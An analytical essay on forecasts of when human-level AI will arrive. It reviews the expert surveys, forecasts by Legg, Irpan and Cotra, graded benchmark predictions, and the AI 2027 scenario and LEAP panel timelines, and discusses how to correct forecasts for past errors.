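Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, argues for treating HLMI and full automation as two versions of one question. Weighting them equally and using medians instead of averages, he gets a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Of seven academic works he found that cited either result from 2023, six gave only the date for tasks (HLMI), and none gave only the later date for occupations (full automation).

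Forecasters outside the surveys reacted earlier. Users of Metaculus, a website that scores predictions, estimated when an AI would be able to pass a university entrance exam, play video games and pass a Turing test. Alexander reports that their estimate fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3, rose by about 15 years for no obvious reason, and dropped sharply around the release of PaLM. ChatGPT and GPT-4 hardly affected it.

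Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried to avoid such swings by using an explicit model. She estimated how much computing it would take to train a system as capable as a human brain, then worked out when someone would be willing to pay for it, given falling prices and growing budgets. In 2020 her median estimate was 2052, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. She did so partly because GPT models had exceeded her expectations, and partly because she had corrected inputs to the model and lowered the standard for what counted.

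### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, has barely changed his predicted date for human-level AI. Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reports that Legg expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036.

At the end of 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged and described it as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its peak was at 2025 and its mean at 2028. The date with an even chance lies between the two. Counting from 2011, the peak is 14 years away and the mean 17, and for this kind of curve

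median = (peak × mean²)^(1/3) = (14 × 17²)^(1/3) ≈ 15.9 years

which is about 2027. TIME describes the forecast as a 50% chance by 2028 and reports that Legg first made it more than two decades ago.

Shane Legg still gives a 50% chance by 2028, but now for "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects full AGI, capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later.

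Keeping a date fixed for so long is itself a change of opinion. On the 2011 curve, human-level AI had about a 36% chance of arriving by the end of 2025 and a 57% chance by the end of 2028. Once 2025 had passed without it, the chance for the remaining three years should have been

(0.57 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.33

By staying at 50%, Legg either took the progress since 2011 as good news or lowered the standard, and he may have done both.

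He also expected that by the end of 2019 there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language, and could solve simple new problems. The closest match is DeepMind's Gato of May 2022, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. Gato lacked hearing, so the error is at least +3 years, or a little less if hearing is ignored.

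### Irpan's three forecasts

Irpan defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work, meaning 95% or more. He has published three sets of dates:

| Forecast made in | 10% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2045 | – | 2050 | 2070 |
| 2020 | 2035 | – | 2045 | 2070 |
| 2024 | 2028 | 2035 | 2045 | 2070 |

He says he chose the exact years by "gut feeling", but he gave specific reasons for moving them. In 2015 he had put only five years between his 10% and 50% dates but twenty between 50% and 90%, a spacing he later called absurd. He had also judged the difficulty of AGI by the research tools of the day, without allowing for better ones. And he raised the share of progress he credited to computing from 50% in 2015 to 65% in 2020 and 80% in 2024.

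In 2020 Irpan also described the most plausible way he could think of for AGI to arrive soon. A useful app built on a large model would bring in money, the money would pay for larger models, and research would concentrate on the few methods that improved with size. He thought this unlikely. In 2024 he wrote that everything he had considered unlikely had come true. He changed the date by which he gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving but kept his 50% date, reasoning that AGI would come fairly quickly if scaling continued to work and would take a long time if it stopped working.

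### What an outcome or a revision can prove

The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's survey gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. If it arrives in 2030, by the survey's definition, that would not show that the respondents were badly calibrated, because events should arrive before good forecasters' 50% dates half the time.

If one forecaster gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 and another gave 90%, its arrival by then would favour the second by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1. Someone who had considered the two equally trustworthy should then be about 64% confident in the second, which is far from proof. Ten unrelated events all arriving before their 50% dates would be much stronger evidence, since the odds against that are 1,023 to 1. But human-level AI will arrive only once, so even a poll of thousands of people has only one outcome to be tested against.

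Revisions to a forecast can reveal more, even before the event. If forecasters can tell that their estimate will probably rise next year, they should raise it now. A good forecaster's probability for a fixed event therefore does not move in a predictable direction, and large rises should be rare.

Irpan gave AGI a 10% chance by 2045 in 2015 and a 50% chance by the same year in 2020. Take 100 events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 10%, so that about 10 of them will happen. If her estimate later reached 50% for 30 of the events, about 15 of those would happen, which is too many. The estimate can reach 50% for at most 20 of the 100, or

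0.10 / 0.50 = 20%

Between 2020 and 2024 Irpan also raised his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2035 from 10% to 25%. By the same reasoning, a rise that large should happen at most 40% of the time, and both rises together at most 8% of the time. This is moderate evidence that his early forecasts gave too little weight to fast progress. The evidence is weaker because he is one of many people whose revisions could have been picked out afterwards.

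The survey's 13-year shift reflects a modest change in probability. In 2022, respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060. The 2023 forecast reached 50% in 2047 and 80% only in 2110. A straight line between those points gives about a 56% chance by 2060, and the true curve is probably a little higher, so the chance rose by perhaps six to ten percentage points, which is an ordinary reaction to a year of news.

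The timing of the survey's changes is more worrying, because its forecasts did not change after GPT-3 and PaLM but did change after products that largely continued the same trend. Together with Cotra's and Irpan's revisions, this suggests that forecasters around 2020 generally underestimated language models. However, they were all reacting to the same few systems, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than three separate findings would be. The Metaculus estimate dropped by 20 years and then rose by 15, so forecasters there probably overreacted at least once.

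### Whether AI has reached human level by December 2026

One can argue that AI has met, or nearly met, Müller and Bostrom's definition, which only requires a machine to match a typical person, not an expert, in most professions. Models now prove theorems, write large programs and operate ordinary office software. Müller and Bostrom thought a machine meeting their definition could very likely pass a classic Turing test, and GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025.

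But many people work as cooks, cleaners, nurses, builders and drivers, and robots cannot yet do most of this work in unfamiliar places. Desk jobs also involve months of learning on the job, which current models do badly. Müller and Bostrom acknowledged that they should have said whether "most" referred to the list of professions or to the jobs that most people do. The second reading gives more weight to common manual jobs.

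AI has not met the definition if physical work counts, but if only cognitive work counts, as in Legg's minimal AGI, a reasonable person could say that it has, or that it will within a year or two. Either answer is compatible with the polls. A straight line from their 10% date of 2022 to their 50% date of 2040 gives about a 19% chance of human-level AI by 2026, so reaching it this year would be a mild surprise.

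High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), as defined in the 2016 survey, has clearly not arrived. The definition requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and no robot has been shown to fold varied clothes as well, as fast and as cheaply as a shop employee. The respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so they thought it most likely would not arrive by then.

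This standard may also be a poor guide to when AI matters most. Muehlhauser pointed out in a review for Open Philanthropy (2016) that machines will probably be far better than people at most jobs by the time they match people at the last one. The record so far fits his point, since AI is decades ahead of forecast in mathematics but behind it in laundry. Irpan's 95% standard and the 2019 survey's 90% standard allow AI to fail at a few tasks, but not at physical work as a whole, so AI has not met those standards either.

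### Good dates and wrong routes

The date a forecaster gives for human-level AI is often only weakly related to the method they favor for reaching it. Müller and Bostrom asked about both, partly to see whether people who thought, for example, that AI needed a body would expect human-level AI later. They found no relevant correlation.

Legg expected computers capable of 10¹⁸ calculations a second to be commonplace by 2020. He also thought neuroscientists would soon understand the brain's main learning systems well enough for engineers to copy them. He expected many groups to then build brain-like designs, and those with promising results to get time on the largest machines.

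The hardware half of this argument has held up fairly well. No supercomputer reached that speed on the standard test until 2022, but growth in computing did make the later models possible. The neuroscience half has not held up, because discoveries about the brain contributed very little to the transformer, and most of DeepMind's early brain-inspired designs have dropped out of use. If AGI arrives around 2028, Legg's date will have been very accurate, but partly for the wrong reasons. Sutskever's 2017 forecast has the same weakness, since he expected competition between agents to supply the last step.

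A forecast based on computing trends can still be accurate even if it is wrong about methods, because faster computers help whichever method works. Irpan's 2015 dates were vulnerable to such a mistake because they depended partly on a shortage of human labels, which mattered much less once models could learn from unlabelled text.

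## Using the record to judge forecasts made now

The researchers who answered the 2016 survey were about right on language tasks, slightly too optimistic about robots and decades too cautious about mathematics. In the 2020s, several groups made numerical forecasts of what AI would do within one to five years. Many of those forecasts can now be checked to see whether such errors persist.

### Test scores

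In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on four tests in each of the next four summers. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* describes the two most notable tests, MATH (competition math problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level). Forecasters greatly underestimated progress on MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that skilled forecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus did best. Progress was slower than forecasters expected on another test, which measured how accurately neural networks classify pictures altered to fool them.

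A larger tournament in 2022 gave similar results. Its 169 participants were experts in the subjects covered and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting geopolitical events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that have known answers. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what AI went on to achieve:

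| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The averages are 9.7% and 24.6%. The same people were too hopeful about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So they did not underestimate technological progress in general.

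A more junior group did much better on test scores. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, which had found most of them through its newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals that held the result |
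|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
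| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The last column covers respondents who gave a range they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. Across the five tests combined, about 81% of the ranges contained it, which is almost perfect calibration. For the two questions about the wider world, 65% did.

Other forecasters predicted far too little progress on one of the same tests. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly, and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

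LEAP's experts did worse still on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems. In late 2025 their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader commented on the post that this was 5 of 15 problems, so the figure is rough, but reaching the 2030 forecast that early still counts against the experts.

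The largest misses are still in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of people who took part. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came in September 2026, so the signed error is

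2026 − 2054 = −28

Specialists who followed AI closely did not do much better. Experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve such a problem by 2040, and Todd gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a wider gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas.

### Revenue, risk and scenarios

An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated AI test scores but overestimated growth in computing and in the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. These results partly fit a pattern that would make current forecasts easier to judge, in which forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate its effects.

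Revenue was an exception to this pattern. The AI Digest respondents, who were about as optimistic as any group, predicted only half of what the three companies earned. Many expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined revenue at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed $100 billion in July. The AI Digest respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did. But they expected over three times as much public concern as there was.

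*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. It describes AI taking over the work of AI companies and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), by two of the scenario's own writers, compared its numbers for 2025 with events and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. In July 2026 they raised the estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a change that takes 12 months in the scenario takes about 18.5 months in reality, and at 75% it takes 16.

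These percentages are averages of very different results. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5%. Its figure for OpenAI's revenue at the end of 2025 was slightly too low. For September 2026 it gave the largest AI company a revenue rate of $38 billion, and Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion. The averages also depend on the method, because counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping similar ones first, raised the February estimate from about 65% to 75% or more. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own predictions, although they published every one with its result.

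Well-known individuals have more often predicted advances too early. By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions and marked four as missed. In the four misses, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, and three people made predictions for 2025. Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman that agents would join the workforce. These predictions are a poor sample of what company leaders expect, because the site chooses the "loudest" ones and people get noticed for saying that something dramatic is about to happen. Todd judged that the leaders were only a little too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what they promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months.

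### Why some groups were too slow and others too fast

Superforecasters learned their skill on questions where things usually stay as they are, and the habit of expecting little change helped them on much of the 2022 tournament. A formula that predicted no change did better than the typical participant, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. But the same habit makes forecasts too low when a test score doubles in a year.

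Many people also misjudge a rising score. Todd admits he did not fully appreciate that, when AI improves at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% on a test is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks in percentage points sees a two-point gain in the first year and expects about two more points in the next. Scores can keep doubling only while they are low, because the curve has to flatten as it nears 100%. The AI Digest respondents who expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise quickly to about 90% made a reasonable guess about the steep part of such a curve, but it was too high.

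Progress also sped up in 2024, and for a while nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

Company leaders see unreleased models months before anyone else, which should help them forecast. But they also have to attract investors and staff, and Sutskever's request for more chips in 2017 shows how a forecast can also serve as a request for resources. A more innocent reason for *AI 2027* to look fast is that it describes the course of events its authors thought most likely. As on Shane Legg's 2011 curve, the most likely year comes before the year by which the chance reaches 50%. A scenario based on the most likely year should therefore turn out too fast more often than not, even if its authors' probabilities are perfect.

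### The routes people expect now

Forecasters disagree about the route to general AI roughly as much as they did in 2016. The table lists five current views and, for each, an observation that would count against it.

| Route | Advocates | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language models with reinforcement learning | Todd | Companies keep spending more, but abilities stop improving |
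| AI that automates AI research | Kokotajlo and Lifland | AI writes nearly all the code, but research goes no faster |
| World models | LeCun | Language models control robots in unfamiliar homes as well as world models do |
| Continual learning | Karpathy and Sutskever | Models that only keep notes become as useful as experienced staff |
| Learning through a body | Some robotics researchers | Robots keep getting their general knowledge from text |

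Todd expected four methods to keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting a model compute for longer before it answers, and surrounding it with software that lets it act as an agent. So far they have. Karpathy, by contrast, told Patel in 2025 that agents would take about a decade to work properly, partly because they can't remember what someone has taught them. The view that intelligence needs a body is the hardest to attach to a date, because a company can sell useful robots without believing it.

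Kokotajlo and Lifland give the most detailed numbers. They forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a simple version of their model, which assumes that the speed-up AI gives to programmers, minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's estimates in mid-2026 were that programmers already worked twice as fast, that this gain doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to working 20 times as fast. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

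5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

and leads to the spring of 2028. But Anthropic's employees estimated in a survey that AI made them four times as fast, while a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times and warned that its figures were probably too low. Starting from 1.04, the gain has to grow from 0.04 to 19, which takes 44 months and leads to early 2030. Most of the disagreement is about how useful AI is today.

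Kokotajlo's date also moved quickly, from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first quarter of 2026, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

### The LEAP panel's date for AGI

The LEAP panel expects general AI much later. In the wave published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that meets two conditions:

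- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree such a system existed. Assuming that would happen, experts put the median date at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters put the median date at 2047.

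The date of 2050 is easy to misread, because it applies only to the cases in which AGI arrives this century. The overall chance by a given year is the product of the two answers. For 2050 it is

0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

and by the same method it is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. A straight line between the last two points puts the even-chance date at about 2057. (Multiplying two medians is only approximate, because different people may have supplied them.)

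The event being forecast is also agreement among panellists, which could come years after the system itself. An earlier LEAP question was more confusing, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) argues. It asked what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. If every panellist is 70% sure of a scenario, they might still expect nearly the whole panel to choose it. The AGI question, by contrast, asks for a probability.

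### Five corrections and their limits

The clearest lesson of the 2016 survey is to forecast each domain separately. But moving every mathematical forecast earlier would have worsened the AI Digest median for FrontierMath, which was right to within a point because its respondents had already taken account of recent progress. LEAP's panellists expected much slower progress, so their forecasts needed the correction. Checking whether a forecaster reasons in the way that caused a past error is therefore useful before adjusting their forecast for it.

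Giving capability and adoption separate dates also helps. Todd expected slower progress in mathematics and programming than occurred, but he correctly predicted no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Epoch AI quotes Patel's summary that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, and useful as fast as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the exception because it grew faster than nearly everyone predicted, so adding a fixed delay to every adoption forecast would have made the revenue forecasts worse.

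Forecasters in 2016 who bet on a single method mostly chose the wrong one, which is a reason to spread probability over several routes. If each of five independent routes had a 15% chance of leading to AGI by some date, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%

The routes are far from independent, though, because all five need chips and investment. A financial crisis could delay them together, and in that case the true figure is lower. Combinations also need their own entries. The combination that mattered most after 2022 was reinforcement learning applied to a pretrained language model, and a list that treated the two as alternatives would have omitted it.

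Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast shows how spreading probability can fail. She used five main guesses about how much computing AGI would take and gave each a weight, yet Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that dropping all but the most plausible guess hardly changes the result. The damage came from a number that every version shared, the rate at which better methods make computing go further. Cotra's main source was the OpenAI study of ImageNet programs, which found that the computing needed had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She marked this down to about 30%, partly because she thought progress on a narrow test would overstate progress toward general AI. The later estimate for leading models is about 200%. With some smaller errors, she had effective computing growing 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. To grow a trillionfold takes

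ln(10¹²) / ln(3.6) ≈ 22 years, or ln(10¹²) / ln(10.7) ≈ 12 years

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. A range for it would have been more useful than four of the five guesses.

Forecasters can also write down in advance what would change their minds. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets such a test for Anthropic's prediction, which it proposes to count as false if it is obvious at the start of July 2027 that AI cannot automate nearly all AI research. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, marks three of its predictions as on track and one as clearly wrong, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Setting such tests makes it harder to explain away a failed forecast, but it doesn't prevent overreaction to new results.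 When OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 25% at the end of 2024, forecasts for 2025 that had been much too low became somewhat too high.

Short-range forecasts are the only ones anyone can score soon, but accuracy on them has been little help in deciding whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with people's views about long-term risks. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Cotra came third out of the 421 respondents, five years after making a long-range forecast that now looks about twenty years too late.

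Short-range results help to test a long-range forecast when the forecast is built from them. *AI 2027* bases its later predictions on what it expects in 2025 and 2026, so slow progress in those years is evidence against its later dates. Assuming progress at 75% of the forecast pace, Kokotajlo and Lifland move the arrival of its automated coder to mid-2027. Their calculation assumes that later steps will lag by the same proportion as earlier ones.

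### A forecast corrected step by step

METR measures AI by the longest software tasks a model can complete 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a task takes a person. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts gave an even chance that AI would reach eight-hour tasks by 2030. Superforecasters gave the same odds by 2028, and the public by 2037.

The nearest past errors come from the 2016 survey's tasks in language and code. Dividing the time each task took by the time forecasters had expected gives

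0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and at least 1.5

for Python, two of the question-answering tasks, the history essay, translation, the third question-answering task and phone banking. From late April 2026 to the end of 2030 is 4.7 years. Multiplying by the smallest and largest ratios gives

4.7 × 0.5 ≈ 2.3 years, and 4.7 × 1.5 ≈ 7 years

or August 2028 and the spring of 2033. If the next error is drawn from the same source as the past seven, it is equally likely to take any of eight places in the order, and six of those lie between the smallest and the largest. The experts' single date has become a range with about a 75% chance of being right. Treating the superforecasters' date in the same way stretches the early end to August 2027, so a range of 2028 to 2030 becomes 2027 to 2033, and the late end could be later still, because phone banking had not been finished when its ratio was calculated.

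The middle ratio is 1.0, so the 2016 errors give no reason to move the centre. The experts' other answers do. When the survey opened, the longest task at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and they expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. That is 1.18 doublings in 8.4 months, or one every 7.1 months. Getting from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.23 doublings, and

1.23 × 7.1 ≈ 9 months

which leads to September 2027, over three years before the end of 2030. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown or, like the respondents of 2016, answered related questions without comparing them. Before the survey had even closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3 hours and 6 minutes. In October Todd thought his own forecast of six hours by the end of the year was on track.

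The centre of the forecast should therefore move to late 2027 or early 2028. The range should still extend into the 2030s, because the trend could break and coding scores fell short of forecasts as recently as 2025, but those years should get a smaller probability. The corrected forecast is centred earlier than the experts' date, covers a wider range, and leaves more room for delay than for early arrival.

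It is of little use for predicting when companies will hand over a day's programming without checking it, because an 80% success rate is too low for that. The method also doesn't work for predicting when AGI will arrive, because no AGI forecast has an agreed outcome from which to calculate a ratio. For this reason, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends scoring forecasters on milestones six to 24 months away.

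### Ten years of one technology

One objection is that all these corrections rest on a single case. The forecasts number in the hundreds, but most of the results depended on the success of large language models. When those models beat expectations on MATH, they were likely to beat them on MMLU too.

Statisticians can put a rough size on the problem. If n errors have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their average is only as informative as that of

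n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the seven errors in the example above are worth 1.75. Nobody knows the true correlation, but any plausible value leaves very little evidence about whether forecasters of AI are too slow in general.

The objection is good, and it is strongest against moving the centre of a forecast. Someone who concluded from the 2012 ImageNet result that AI beats expectations, and moved every date earlier, would have made the forecasts for driverless cars even worse. Astral Codex Ten identifies two breaks in the trends so far, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in the length of tasks around 2024. Both sped up progress, but two breaks are too few to predict whether a third would do the same.

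Widening a forecast's range takes less evidence, because it only requires that forecasters have been wrong by large amounts in both directions, as they have with cars, laundry and theorems. Other technologies provide a little more evidence, such as the 2022 tournament's misses on hydrogen, which had nothing to do with language models. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.
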